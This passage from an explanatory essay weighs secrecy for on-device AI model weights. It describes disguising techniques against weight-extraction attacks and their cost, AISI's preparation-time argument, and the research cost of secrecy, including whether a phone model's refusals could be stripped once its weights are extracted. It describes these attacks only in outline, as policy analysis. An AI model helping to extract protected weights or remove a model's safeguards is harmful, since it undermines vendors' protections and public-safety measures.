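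Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise, which reduced the attacker's accuracy to about what it would have been without the weights. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. It is also slow, taking 0.9 seconds to run one block of a small model in their prototype. The graphics chip's calculations took about 0.005 seconds of that, and the rest was spent disguising data, moving it between processors and restoring the results. A polished version would be much faster, but the older disguises were about as slow in the same test, and a phone vendor has to generate every word of an answer this way.

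The public-safety argument for secrecy is stronger when a model can do something that no open model can. AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest models before others can run similar ones without safeguards. Leaking the weights of a leading closed model would shorten that time, but leaking a phone model doesn't, because far stronger open models are already available. The argument would apply to a built-in model only if it overtook the open ones at something dangerous. Outsiders have the least evidence about whether Apple's 20-billion-parameter model has done so.

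Özcan and colleagues would add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that a vendor can publish weights later but can't take them back. These are fair reasons to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, but weaker reasons to spend money disguising a model when a closely related one is already public.

Secrecy also has a downside for the public. Kapoor and colleagues note that some safety and security research is impossible without the weights, and AISI says this includes some of its own. Outside researchers can ask Nano 4 questions through Google's interface, but they can't examine how it would behave without the surrounding software unless Google gives them the weights or they extract them. So it remains unclear whether its refusals are harder to remove than Gemma's.
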